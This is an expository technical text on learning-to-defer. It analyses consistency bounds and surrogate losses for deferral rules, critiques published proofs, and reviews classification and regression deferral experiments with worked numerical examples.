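$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(g,r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal R)\;\leq\;\sqrt{2\epsilon_1}+\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\overline w_j\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\underline w_j}}.$$

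Here $\epsilon_1$ is the excess cross-entropy of the predictor and $\epsilon_2$ is the excess surrogate loss of the deferral rule. The factor in front contains the upper bounds on the weights, and the denominator contains the lower bounds.

For a fixed input, the proof splits the excess cost into two parts. The first is the harm from freezing $g$, which is at most the excess error of $g$ at that input, as shown earlier. This part leads to the term $\sqrt{2\epsilon_1}$. The second is the harm from choosing the wrong agent for the frozen $g$.

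For that part, let $W(x)$ be the sum of all $J+1$ expected weights at $x$, and let $p_j=\mathbb E[1-c_j\mid x]/W(x)$ be the target shares. If the rule picks agent $i$ although agent $k$ is the cheapest, the excess cost is $W(x)(p_k-p_i)$. Choosing an agent is therefore like choosing a label whose probability is $p_j$. A rule that picks $i$ must give it at least as large a share as $k$. The least costly way to do this is to give each of them half of their combined target share, which raises the normalised logistic loss by

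$$p_k\ln\frac{2p_k}{p_k+p_i}+p_i\ln\frac{2p_i}{p_k+p_i}\;\geq\;\frac{(p_k-p_i)^2}{2}.$$

The inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on distances between probability distributions. If $\Delta(x)$ is the excess surrogate loss at $x$, then $p_k-p_i\leq\sqrt{2\Delta(x)/W(x)}$, and the excess cost is at most

$$W(x)\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta(x)}{W(x)}}.$$

The square root is concave, so the inequality still holds after averaging over the inputs. Earlier proofs relied on adjusting every score freely, which is impossible when the model's score is fixed. Mao and colleagues instead adjusted the shares, which a fixed score does not limit.

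The published bound replaces the $W(x)$ in front by its highest possible value and the one under the root by a lower bound. This step causes trouble when an expert's weight can be close to zero. Suppose there are two experts without fees, $\epsilon_2=0.01$, and a wrong answer from an expert costs somewhat less than 1:

| Cost of an expert's wrong answer | Lowest weight per expert | Second-stage term as published | Term with $W(x)$ cancelled first |
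|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.24 |

Without fees, a system's deferral loss cannot exceed 1, so the published term is useless in the lower half of the table. The last row is for the plain right-or-wrong cost, the most common choice in experiments.

The infinity comes from the proof, not the loss. Cancelling $W(x)$ before bounding it gives $\sqrt{2W(x)\Delta(x)}$. Since $W(x)$ is at most $J+1$, the second-stage term becomes $\sqrt{2(J+1)\epsilon_2}$, which needs no lower bound on the weights, only that the expected weights be nonnegative. With one expert, the term is $2\sqrt{\epsilon_2}$, the function in the three-number example.

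This version is nearly exact in some cases. The small and medium language models in the earlier example answer a query correctly with probabilities 0.60 and 0.90, so their weights add up to 1.5 and their target shares are 0.40 and 0.60. Choosing the small model raises the probability of error by 0.30. A rule can choose it only if the rule's surrogate loss at this query is at least 0.0302 above the minimum, and for that excess the bound on the increase in error is $\sqrt{2\times1.5\times0.0302}\approx0.301$.

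Because of the square root, a strong guarantee requires a very small surrogate excess. To ensure that a rule for three agents is within 0.02 of the best one, developers need an excess below about 0.00007. The excess is measured over the whole population, so a low training loss alone does not show that it is this small. Mao and colleagues point out that standard bounds on the complexity of the class can limit the excess in terms of the sample size. With the mean absolute error in place of the logarithm, the second-stage term is $(J+1)\epsilon_2$, which shrinks in proportion to the surrogate excess.

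### Zero-cost rules and fees

The realizable-consistency theorem in the 2023 paper assumes that deferring to expert $j$ has a constant cost $\beta_j$, whether or not the expert is right. If every $\beta_j$ is positive, a system can have zero cost only if it never defers and its base predictor is perfect, so the theorem covers only systems that don't need their experts. If some $\beta_j$ is zero, deferring every input to that expert has zero cost, even if the expert is always wrong.

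The proof also contains an error. It multiplies the scores of a rule that never defers by ever larger numbers, which is supposed to send the experts' terms in the loss to zero. But the term $-(1-\beta_j)\ln s_j$ goes to infinity as the share $s_j$ goes to zero, unless $\beta_j=1$.

The conclusion still holds if the class contains constant score differences and the fees $\beta_j$ lie between 0 and 1. With a perfect predictor, the weights are 1 for the model and $1-\beta_j$ for expert $j$ at every input. A constant rule can therefore match the target shares everywhere, and it never defers because the model has the largest share.

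The theorem can fail if the class of scoring functions lacks constants. Suppose each input has two features, $u$ and $v$, and the system defers when the score difference $w_1u+w_2v$ is positive. This class is closed under scaling, as the theorem requires. Suppose also that the model is perfect and the only expert has a cost of 0.5, so the loss is lowest where the score difference is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(10,10)$ each make up 49.5 percent of cases, and $(1,2)$ makes up the rest. Fitting the two common inputs pushes $w_1$ to about −0.69 and $w_2$ to about 0.62. The score difference at $(1,2)$ is then above 0.5, so the system defers and incurs the expert's cost. Setting $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=0$ would have kept every case with the model, at no cost.

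### The 2025 losses

In 2025 Mao and colleagues set out to obtain realizable consistency for costs based on errors. With a single expert, their logistic loss is

$$c_0\ln(1+e^{-f})+c_1\ln(1+e^{f}),$$

so the cost of each agent penalises a preference for that agent. If both agents are right, both weights are zero and the record has no influence. In the three-number example, input 10 drops out. Multiplying $x-0.5$ by 10 already brings the average loss down to about 0.0013, and larger factors bring it as close to zero as desired.

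The proof for any class closed under scaling works the same way. Wherever a zero-cost rule picks an agent, that agent's weight is zero. Scaling up the scores drives the remaining term towards zero, so the infimum of the surrogate loss over the class is zero. A wrong choice adds at least its cost times $\ln 2$ to the surrogate loss, so a surrogate loss near zero forces the deferral loss towards zero. For two agents, the surrogate is also the $\tau$-weighted loss, because $\tau_0=c_1$ and $\tau_1=c_0$.

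Mao and colleagues also prove an H-consistency bound for two agents. For the logistic loss, it has the same form as the 2023 bound, with the lowest possible costs in the denominator, and the same problem with right-or-wrong costs. As before, cancelling the total before bounding it solves the problem. With the hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-t\}$, instead of the logistic loss, $\Gamma$ is linear and the constants disappear.

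For $J+1$ agents, the 2025 loss subtracts a constant from the $\tau$ weights:

$$L_{2025}(r,x,y)=-\sum_{j=0}^{J}\big(\tau_j-(J-1)\big)\ln s_j(x).$$

With three agents and no fees, the weights for agents 0, 1 and 2 are:

| Agents that are right | $1-c_j$ (2023) | $\tau_j$ | $\tau_j-1$ (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 only | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Agents 0 and 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
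| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

When agents 0 and 1 are right, the loss is $\ln s_2$, which falls without limit as the share of agent 2 goes to zero. Lowering that share is correct, since agent 2 is wrong, but one such example could outweigh all the others. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore assumes that at most one agent is right on any example. The accompanying H-consistency bound assumes that no weight is negative, which is the same condition for plain right-or-wrong costs. Under that condition, $\Gamma(t)=2\sqrt t$ for the logistic version with any number of agents.

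This assumption removes most of the difference between the 2025 loss and the 2023 loss. If a zero-cost rule exists, at least one agent is right on each example. The assumption allows at most one, so exactly one is right, and the table shows that the two losses then have equal weights. The 2023 loss is therefore realizable-consistent under the same conditions, provided training can adjust all the scores. The 2025 loss solves the problem for two agents, but for three or more its guarantee excludes the cases that caused the problem, where several agents are right on the same example.

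The $\tau$-weighted loss avoids negative weights, but the scaling argument fails for this loss when there are three or more agents. With three agents, if only agent 0 is right, the two wrong agents still have a weight of 1 each, so the loss goes to infinity as their shares go to zero.

Replacing the logarithm with the mean absolute error removes the limit on how many agents can be right on the same input. As shown earlier, the loss is then effectively $\sum_j c_js_j$, whichever weights it uses. Scaling up the scores of a zero-cost rule drives this sum to zero. The chosen agent's share is at least $1/(J+1)$, so the deferral loss is at most $J+1$ times the sum. Applying the same comparison to expected costs at each input gives a linear H-consistency bound, again with no limit on overlap. The drawback is the slow training described earlier.

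### The 2025 comparison

Mao and colleagues compared the logistic versions of the two losses on four image collections. They simulated three experts that covered 30, 30 and 40 percent of the classes. Each expert was right on every image from the classes it covered and wrong on all others. The deferral rule was a 16-layer residual network trained for 200 passes through the data. The table gives the system's mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs.

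| Data | 2023 loss | 2025 loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 ± 0.14 | 93.34 ± 0.18 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 ± 0.19 | 68.70 ± 0.23 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 96.30 ± 0.06 | 96.47 ± 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 ± 0.17 | 46.62 ± 0.24 | 0.81 |

The differences are small but larger than expected from the variation between runs. They cannot come from the weights, because exactly one expert is right on every image, so both losses give that expert a weight of 1 and the others 0. When the same scores are free to vary, both losses are the ordinary cross-entropy for sorting images into three groups of classes. The differences must come from something else in the training, for example how the two methods set the score of agent 0, which the 2023 form keeps fixed.

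The set-up also makes some of the accuracies less impressive than they look. Tiny ImageNet has the same number of images in each class, so always choosing the third expert would be right 40 percent of the time. The better of the two learned rules improves on that by less than seven percentage points. It sent 26.8, 38.2 and 35.0 percent of the images to the three experts, while a perfect rule would have sent 30, 30 and 40 percent.

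Mao and colleagues say they aimed only to match earlier losses on such data. They expected an advantage when the class contains a zero-cost rule. They tested that case on artificial data with linear rules, but with a one-stage loss. That loss reached almost 100 percent accuracy, while two earlier one-stage losses did not. A two-stage test would need agents who are often right together, and the paper lists overlapping expertise as future work.

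### Easier problems, faster guarantees

Between a zero-cost problem and an arbitrary one lie problems where the best agent is usually clear. Write $\gamma(x)$ for the margin between the two lowest expected costs at $x$. A low-noise condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, limits how often it is small, as in the analysis of CARROT:

$$P[\gamma(X)\leq t]\;\leq\;B\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{for all } t>0,$$

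with constants $B>0$ and $0\leq\alpha<1$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer close decisions. Mao and colleagues proved in 2025 that a surrogate with a square-root bound at every input then has an excess deferral loss of order $\epsilon^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the surrogate's excess plus its gap. The exponent is $1/2$ at $\alpha=0$, rises to $2/3$ at $\alpha=1/2$ and approaches 1 as $\alpha$ does. The result requires the class of rules to reach the Bayes-optimal deferral loss.

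If the margin is always at least some $\gamma_0 > 0$, the rate is linear. At each input, the rule either picks the agent with the lowest cost or has an excess cost of at least $\gamma_0$. For the one-minus-cost logistic loss, the square of the excess cost is at most $2W(x)\Delta(x)$, so the excess cost is at most $2W(x)\Delta(x)/\gamma_0$.

The clinic's three kinds of photograph have margins of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.10, and the expected weights add up to at most 2.55. The linear bound is therefore $170\,\epsilon$, and the square-root bound is $\sqrt{5.1\,\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon=0.01$ they are 1.70 and 0.23, so the linear bound is worse. It is better only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00018, so the low-noise result improves the guarantee only in the last stage of a very successful training run.

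Mao and colleagues describe the existence of a zero-cost rule as a special case of a margin that stays above a constant. This is not generally true in deferral, because two agents who are both always right have a margin of zero. In the three-number example, the margin is zero in 80 percent of cases. A better definition would compare the lowest cost with the next higher cost, since choosing between tied agents does not change the cost. The calculation above also works with that definition.

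### What the entropy formula measures

All these bounds depend on the surrogate's minimizability gap, and one of its two terms has an exact formula. Montreuil and colleagues derive it for the $\tau$-weighted loss as part of their analysis of the gap for several experts. Write $\bar\tau_j=\mathbb E[\tau_j\mid x]$ and let $S(x)$ be the sum of the $\bar\tau_j$. At a single input, the expected logistic loss is

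$$-\sum_{j=0}^{J}\bar\tau_j\ln s_j(x)=S(x)\Big(-\sum_{j=0}^{J}\frac{\bar\tau_j}{S(x)}\ln s_j(x)\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy between the target shares and the rule's shares. It is lowest when the two agree, where it equals the *entropy* of the target shares, $H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$. If the class can produce any scores at an input, the lowest expected loss there is $S(x)\,H(\bar\tau/S(x))$.

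This is the pointwise minimum, not the gap. The gap is

$$\mathcal M_L(\mathcal R)=\mathcal E_L^*(\mathcal R)-\mathbb E_x\big[S(x)\,H(\bar\tau/S(x))\big],$$

and the formula gives only the amount to subtract. The entropy can be large while the gap is zero, as it is for the class of all functions. The best-in-class loss $\mathcal E_L^*(\mathcal R)$ has no such formula, because it depends on how the class ties the decisions at different inputs together.

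The same calculation works for the one-minus-cost weights and explains the figures in the three-number example. At inputs 0 and 1, one agent has all the weight, so the entropy is zero. At input 10, the two agents each have weight 1, and the minimum is $2\ln2$. The average of 1.109 comes entirely from input 10, and the gap of 0.138 comes almost entirely from the cases at 0 and 1 that the straight line fits badly. With the $\tau$ weights, both the average and the gap are zero.

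The formula also helps in reading a training curve. If the model is right and ten experts are wrong, the $\tau$ weights add up to 100 and the lowest possible loss is about 239.74. Equal shares for all eleven agents give a loss of about 239.79, so learning the right choice can lower the loss on this record by only about 0.05. A rule within 0.03 of the minimum can still pick a wrong expert. A high, nearly flat loss is normal in such a pool and does not by itself mean that training has failed.

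The consistency bound also depends on the total weight $S(x)$. By the argument used for the 2023 loss, the excess cost at an input is at most $\sqrt{2S(x)\Delta(x)}$. For the $\tau$-weighted loss, $S(x)$ is $J$ times the expected total cost of all agents. For the same surrogate excess, the guarantee is therefore tighter when the agents are accurate, and adding experts who are often wrong loosens it.

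### A linear bound from 2026

Recent theory has extended linear bounds to systems that train all their models. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study $T$ classifiers and a router that picks one of them for each input. The router gives classifier $t$ a share $s_t(x)$, and training minimises the sum of each share times that classifier's hinge loss, including a term for the cost of running it. With $K$ labels, they prove that

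$$\text{excess deferral cost}\;\leq\;T(K-1)\times\text{excess hinge loss}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one for $\sum_jc_js_j$, where the factor is the number of agents. The additional factor $K-1$ appears because the classifiers are still being trained, so their errors need a surrogate. With three classifiers and ten labels, a hinge excess of 0.01 allows an excess cost of up to 0.27. With a hundred labels it allows up to 2.97, which is uninformative if running a model costs much less than an error.

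The theorem establishes Bayes-consistency and compares the system with the best of all functions, so a limited class of functions can still fail as in the three-number example. Liu, Regol and colleagues prove a similar linear result for cascades and also use unlabelled inputs to correct a trained router. With high probability, their correction finds the best classifier for an input if the confidence interval for the improvement is narrower than the margin between the best and second-best choices.

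## Deferral when the answer is a number

*Regression* means predicting a number, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's temperature, instead of a label. A numerical answer is almost never exactly right, so the penalty depends on how far it is from the truth, and that distance may have no upper limit. Two-stage deferral still works, but the form of the rule, the guarantees and the reasons for deferring all change.

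### Why the deferral rule must be a separate function

In classification, a system can add "ask expert 1" and "ask expert 2" to its list of labels and pick the option with the highest score. In regression, there is no finite list to extend, and the base predictor outputs only one number. The size of that number doesn't indicate confidence. A predicted price of 300,000 is no more certain than one of 200,000, so the prediction can't be compared with an expert's score or a threshold. Mao and colleagues' 2024 framework for regression therefore uses a separate function that gives each of the $J+1$ agents a score.

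According to *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), most methods that let a regression model abstain train a separate model to estimate the first one's uncertainty, then set a threshold on that estimate. But the estimate does not indicate whether an expert would do better.

### Costs and training loss

Let $L$ be a measure of error, such as the squared difference $(g(x)-y)^2$ or the absolute difference $|g(x)-y|$. The costs are

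$$c_0=L(g(x),y),\qquad c_j=L(m_j(x),y)+\beta_j\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,J.$$

Fees are in the same units as the error, so with squared error, a fee of 4 is as bad as missing the true value by 2.

With $g$ frozen, Mao and colleagues train the rule on the $\tau$-weighted loss described earlier, which weights each agent by the total cost of the others. The one-minus-cost weights don't suit regression, because a squared error of 9 would get a weight of −8. Montreuil and colleagues instead subtract each cost from an upper bound $C_0$, which keeps the weights positive, but in regression this bound may have to be large. Suppose the model's cost is 1, the only expert's cost is 4 and $C_0=100$. The weights are then 99 and 96, which give nearly equal target shares of 0.51 and 0.49. The $\tau$ weights require no upper bound, and in this example they are 4 and 1, which give target shares of 0.80 and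 0.20.

### Why the guarantees assume bounded costs

The guarantee for the second stage does need an upper bound. Let $\bar c_j$ be the highest possible cost of agent $j$, and let $t$ be the excess surrogate loss of the rule plus the surrogate's minimizability gap. If the classification loss used in training has a consistency bound of the form $\kappa t^{\alpha}$, with $\kappa>0$ and $0<\alpha\leq 1$, Mao and colleagues prove that

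$$\mathcal E_{\text{def}}(r)-\mathcal E^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal R)+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}(\mathcal R)\;\leq\;\Big(J\sum_{j=0}^{J}\bar c_j\Big)^{1-\alpha}\kappa\,t^{\alpha}.$$

For the logistic loss, the right side is $\sqrt{2J\sum_j\bar c_j\,t}$. (The 2024 paper subtracts the wrong minimum on the left side, which Mao corrects in the thesis.)

If the costs have no upper limit, no single function of the surrogate loss's excess over its minimum can bound the deferral loss for all distributions. Suppose that at every input the model's expected cost is 1,000.1 and the only expert's is 1,000, because both miss an unpredictable target by about 32. A rule that narrowly prefers the model loses 0.1 per case, but its surrogate loss is only about 0.0000025 above the minimum. With larger costs, the same loss of 0.1 would correspond to an even smaller surrogate excess.

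This assumption is awkward for squared error, which has no limit if the noise follows a normal distribution. The logistic bound needs less, however. Averaging the earlier bound for a single input, $\sqrt{2J\,\mathbb E[T\mid x]\,\Delta(x)}$, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sqrt{2J\,\mathbb E[T]\;t},$$

so for a given population it is enough that the average total cost is finite. The linear bound for the hinge loss with one expert doesn't contain the highest possible cost at all.

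The bound given earlier for the whole system also applies here. Squared error is already smooth, so the first stage can minimise $c_0$ directly, and the first stage's excess enters the bound without the square root that cross-entropy introduces in classification.

### Noise and bias

Let $\mu(x)$ be the average of the true answers at $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ their variance. For squared error, the model's expected cost splits into two parts:

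$$\mathbb E[c_0\mid x]=\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(g(x)-\mu(x))^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

The noise is the same for every predictor, while the squared bias depends on the predictor the developers froze. An expert whose answer depends only on $x$ has the same noise, a squared bias of its own and a fee. The noise cancels in the comparison, so the Bayes-optimal rule keeps the case if

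$$(g(x)-\mu(x))^2\;\leq\;\min_{j\geq1}\big\{(m_j(x)-\mu(x))^2+\beta_j\big\}.$$

If the first stage could choose any function and had unlimited data, it would find $g=\mu$. The left side would then be zero everywhere, and no expert with the same information could improve on the model, even on very noisy inputs. Such experts are useful only because real predictors have bias, which comes from a limited function class or too little training data.

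### Fitting a straight line to a curve

In this invented example, $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $y$ is $x^2$ plus noise with variance 0.01. The base predictor must be a straight line. Because the curve is symmetric about $x=0$, the best line is flat, at the curve's average height of $1/3$. Its expected loss at $x$ is $0.01+(x^2-1/3)^2$. The only expert knows the curve, and deferring to it adds a penalty of 0.04 to the noise variance, so its expected loss is 0.05 everywhere.

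The system should defer when the squared bias exceeds 0.04, which means that $x^2$ differs from $1/3$ by more than 0.2. This happens when $|x|$ is below 0.365 or above 0.730.

| Inputs | Share of cases | Model's average cost | Expert's cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ below 0.365 | 36.5% | 0.095 | 0.05 | defer |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ from 0.365 to 0.730 | 36.5% | 0.024 | 0.05 | keep |
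| $\lvert x\rvert$ above 0.730 | 27.0% | 0.206 | 0.05 | defer |

The best rule defers about 63 percent of the inputs and has an average loss of about 0.040, compared with 0.099 for never deferring and 0.050 for always deferring. The noise is equal at every input, so all the variation in the model's loss comes from bias.

This rule has four cut-offs. A deferral rule with linear scores has at most one, and the best such rule sends every input to the expert, for a loss of 0.050. A simple base predictor may therefore need a fairly flexible deferral rule, because the points where a line crosses a curve can form a complicated pattern.

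The whole-system bound holds here but is loose. For each input, some straight line passes through the curve at that point, so the pointwise floor is the noise alone, 0.01. The first-stage gap is $0.099-0.01=0.089$. The system with the best rule is 0.030 above the floor, about a third of what the bound allows.

#### Noise still affects training

Noise cancels in the optimal rule but not in the $\tau$ weights. At $x=1$, the model's expected cost is 0.454 and the expert's is 0.05, so the expert's target share is $0.454/0.504=0.90$. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.01, the costs would be 1.444 and 1.04, and the target share would fall to 0.58. Deferring would still reduce the expected cost by 0.404, but a small error in the scores could reverse the choice.

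One remedy is to subtract the lowest cost on each record from all of that record's costs before computing the weights. This changes the deferral loss by an amount that does not depend on the rule, so the optimal rule stays the same. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, the subtraction would raise the target share from 0.58 to about 0.68. Mao and colleagues used the unadjusted costs.

### Rejection as a special case

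Before this framework, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, studied a system that either predicts a number or declines at a cost $c(x)$. Declining is the same as deferring to one expert whose cost does not depend on the true answer. With one expert, the $\tau$-weighted loss becomes the loss of Cheng and colleagues if $c_1=c(x)$ and $c_0$ is the squared error. They train the predictor and the rejection rule together and also allow other functions in place of the logistic loss. Their system predicts only if the rule's score is positive.

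They proved that the optimal predictor is $\mu(x)$ and that the optimal rule rejects when $\sigma^2(x)>c(x)$. The rule compares only the noise with the cost of rejecting because the ideal predictor has no bias and the cost of rejecting does not include the noise. For a frozen predictor $g$, the rule must also include the squared bias, so it rejects when $\sigma^2(x)+(g(x)-\mu(x))^2>c(x)$. In the curve example, the expert's expected cost is 0.05 everywhere, so deferring is equivalent to rejecting at a cost of 0.05. The variance is 0.01, so a rule based on variance alone would never reject, and the system's cost would be 0.099 instead of 0.040.

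Cheng and colleagues also bounded the excess cost by the excess surrogate loss $u$. For the hinge and sigmoid losses, the bound is $u$ itself. For the logistic loss, they give the smaller of $2u$ and $2\sqrt{(M+C)u}$, where $M$ and $C$ are upper limits on the expected squared error and the rejection cost. The bound $2u$ cannot be right in general. If the variance is 1 and the rejection cost is 1.1, a rule that scores every input zero rejects them all, and its excess cost is 0.1 per case. Its $u$ is about 0.0024, so $2u$ is about 0.005, well below the excess cost, while the square-root expression gives 0.14.

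Another problem with joint training is that the rule can learn to reject everything early on, when the predictor's errors are large, and the predictor then gets almost no gradient. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by training the predictor alone for the first 200 of 1,000 passes on the smaller data sets. A two-stage system doesn't have this problem, because it finishes training the predictor before it starts training the rule.

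One of their data sets was Airfoil, a public collection of noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. A small neural network that always answered had a mean squared error of 12.96. Allowing it to reject gave these averages over ten runs:

| Cost of rejecting | Rejected | Squared error on accepted cases | Squared error on rejected cases | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 62.2% | 4.23 | 37.80 | 7.20 |
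| 16 | 24.9% | 6.84 | 72.80 | 9.15 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 11.17 | 96.55 | 11.68 |

All three totals are below the cost of always answering and the cost of always rejecting, so the system clearly found cases that the model predicted badly. The gain was much smaller when the rejection cost was low compared with the model's errors. When guessing people's ages from photographs with a rejection cost of 60, the system rejected 95 percent of the photographs and had a cost of 59.80, almost exactly the cost of rejecting them all.

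Cheng and colleagues also tested BreastPathQ, in which a model estimates the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. With a rejection cost of 0.015, the system rejected 53 percent of the images and had an average cost of 0.0111 per image, compared with 0.0168 for a model that always answered. Rejected images would go to a pathologist, and using the same rejection cost for every image assumes the pathologist is equally reliable on all of them. This assumption cannot be tested on these data, because the recorded true answer is one pathologist's score. A deferral system would need a second score for each image to learn where pathologists make mistakes.

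A related approach, *selective regression*, fixes the share of cases to reject instead of a penalty for rejecting them. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies this approach to forecasts and defines risk as the average loss on the accepted ones. This risk does not depend on who handles the rejected cases or how well, so it cannot guide a choice between experts.

### Experiments with several experts

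Mao and colleagues tested regression with up to three experts on Airfoil and two other small public data sets, Housing (house prices) and Concrete (the strength of concrete mixes). The base predictor and the deferral rule were both linear. The experts were neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers. The researchers split each data set at random into 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing, and repeated this three times. In half the runs, they added penalties of 4, 8 and 12 for deferring to the three experts.

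The table gives the mean squared error of the whole system, excluding fees, and its standard deviation over the three splits. One-stage training fits the predictor and the rule together, so it has no separate base model.

| Data | Fees | Training | Base model | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | no | one-stage | – | 18.98 ± 2.44 | 13.16 ± 0.93 | 8.53 ± 1.57 |
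| Airfoil | no | two-stage | 23.35 ± 1.90 | 18.64 ± 1.96 | 13.33 ± 0.92 | 8.81 ± 1.56 |
| Airfoil | yes | one-stage | – | 18.83 ± 2.14 | 13.79 ± 0.75 | 8.64 ± 1.40 |
| Airfoil | yes | two-stage | 23.35 ± 1.90 | 19.15 ± 1.99 | 15.12 ± 0.62 | 10.06 ± 1.54 |
| Housing | no | one-stage | – | 14.85 ± 5.40 | 14.75 ± 3.53 | 12.43 ± 2.03 |
| Housing | no | two-stage | 22.72 ± 7.68 | 16.26 ± 5.58 | 14.82 ± 3.60 | 12.02 ± 1.97 |
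| Housing | yes | one-stage | – | 15.17 ± 5.18 | 15.07 ± 2.88 | 14.80 ± 3.48 |
| Housing | yes | two-stage | 22.72 ± 7.68 | 16.24 ± 4.64 | 15.62 ± 3.04 | 14.87 ± 4.04 |
| Concrete | no | one-stage | – | 104.38 ± 5.55 | 41.08 ± 2.05 | 37.83 ± 2.60 |
| Concrete | no | two-stage | 120.20 ± 8.09 | 114.73 ± 6.50 | 44.46 ± 5.34 | 36.75 ± 1.76 |
| Concrete | yes | one-stage | – | 105.01 ± 5.40 | 39.52 ± 2.81 | 38.46 ± 1.79 |
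| Concrete | yes | two-stage | 120.20 ± 8.09 | 114.11 ± 5.34 | 39.93 ± 2.77 | 37.51 ± 2.32 |

On Airfoil and Concrete, the improvement over the base model with two or three experts is far larger than the variation between splits. The table leaves out the consultation fees, but the improvement mostly remains when they are counted. On Airfoil with three experts and two-stage training, the squared error fell by 13.29 and no fee exceeded 12, so the deferral loss must have fallen however often the system deferred. The same argument applies to every two-stage result on Airfoil and Concrete, and to Housing with one expert. On Housing with two or three experts, the error fell by less than the highest fee, so whether the deferral loss fell depends on deferral rates that Mao and colleagues do not report for those runs.

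#### One stage or two

One-stage training had a lower error than two-stage training in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Mao and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors accumulating over the two stages. Most of the differences were small. Without fees, the two methods differed by at most 0.34 on Airfoil, where the standard deviations ranged from 0.92 to 2.44. With all three experts and no fees, two-stage training did slightly better on Housing and Concrete.

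One-stage training has its clearest advantages on Concrete with one expert and no fees (104.38 against 114.73) and on Airfoil with two experts and fees (13.79 against 15.12). Each gap is roughly two standard deviations, but three splits are too few to show that the advantage is real. Both methods presumably used the same splits, so the differences within each split would be more informative than the separate standard deviations. The Airfoil comparison is also weaker because a system can reduce its squared error by consulting experts more often, which incurs more fees.

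#### Choosing between experts, or just using better models

As in the 2023 image experiment, the gain could come mostly from better experts. Mao's thesis, completed in 2025, adds the missing comparison for Housing with two-stage training and no fees:

| Experts available | Share deferred | Learned rule | Largest expert alone | Random choice at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 16.26 | 17.37 | 17.77 |
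| 1 and 2 | 93% | 14.82 | 15.07 | 15.43 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 99% | 12.02 | 12.72 | 12.92 |

The learned rule did better than the largest expert alone in every row, but the gains of 0.25 to 1.11 were smaller than the rule's own standard deviations, which ranged from 1.97 to 5.58. Most of the improvement over the base model's 22.72 came from replacing a linear model with a neural network. With all three experts available, the system left about 1 percent of the houses to the base model.

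The results of Cheng and colleagues also suggest this. Without rejection, their networks had squared errors of 12.57 on Housing and 34.44 on Concrete, close to the three-expert systems' 12.02 and 36.75. On Airfoil, the three-expert system did better, with an error of 8.81 against 12.96. The comparison is rough because the splits and training differed.

The deferral rates may have been high because the linear base model was worse than the experts almost everywhere, or because the linear rule could not isolate the cases where the base model was good enough, as in the curve example. Repeating the experiment with a more flexible rule would help to distinguish between these explanations.

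### Experts who know more than the input

So far the experts' answers have depended only on $x$. An expert with more information can predict part of what the deferral rule has to treat as noise. In the curve example, the loss from deferring to an expert who could measure $y$ directly would be just the fee of 0.04. The best rule would then defer about 69 percent of the inputs instead of 63 percent, and would consult this expert even where the model had no bias, as long as the noise variance exceeded 0.04.

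Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, use a more general split that covers this case. The system must decide before it sees the expert's forecast $H$, so it treats both $H$ and the target $Y$ as uncertain. Given what the system knows,

$$\mathbb E[(H-Y)^2]=(\mathbb E H-\mathbb E Y)^2+\operatorname{Var}(H)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(H,Y).$$

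The last term is the covariance, which is large when the forecast tends to rise and fall with the target. Suppose the target has variance 1. An expert who always forecasts the target's mean has an expected squared error of 1. A second expert's forecasts are too high by 0.5 on average, but they have variance 0.8 and covariance 0.8 with the target. Their expected squared error is $0.25+0.8+1-1.6=0.45$, so the biased expert is the better one to consult.

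The method learns these quantities from past records containing the target and every available expert's forecast. It assumes that the relationships between them change as the series moves between hidden regimes, for example when demand shifts. At each step it estimates every agent's squared error plus fee and picks the agent with the lowest total. This is the cost-estimation approach described earlier, here applied to a changing series. The system is not strictly two-stage, because its own forecast keeps adapting. To satisfy the assumption of bounded costs, the researchers rescale the target and the forecasts to a limited range and measure squared error on that scale. A large error near the edge of the range therefore counts for less than it would in the original units.

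The method was tested on series from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, with four linear experts each, and compared with eight *bandit* algorithms, which learn from the results of their own choices. The costs include fees.

| Series | New method | Best of the eight others | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi (fee 0.22) | 0.954 | 0.966 | 1.2% |
| Jena (no fee) | 2.502 | 2.768 | 9.6% |
| Melbourne (no fee) | 2.321 | 2.360 | 1.7% |

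In Delhi, the system consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds, so its result there depends almost entirely on its own forecasts. In Jena and Melbourne, it consulted one in every round, so the gains came from choosing between experts. The new method's cost was the same to three decimals across three random seeds, but this does not show how the method would perform in another period.

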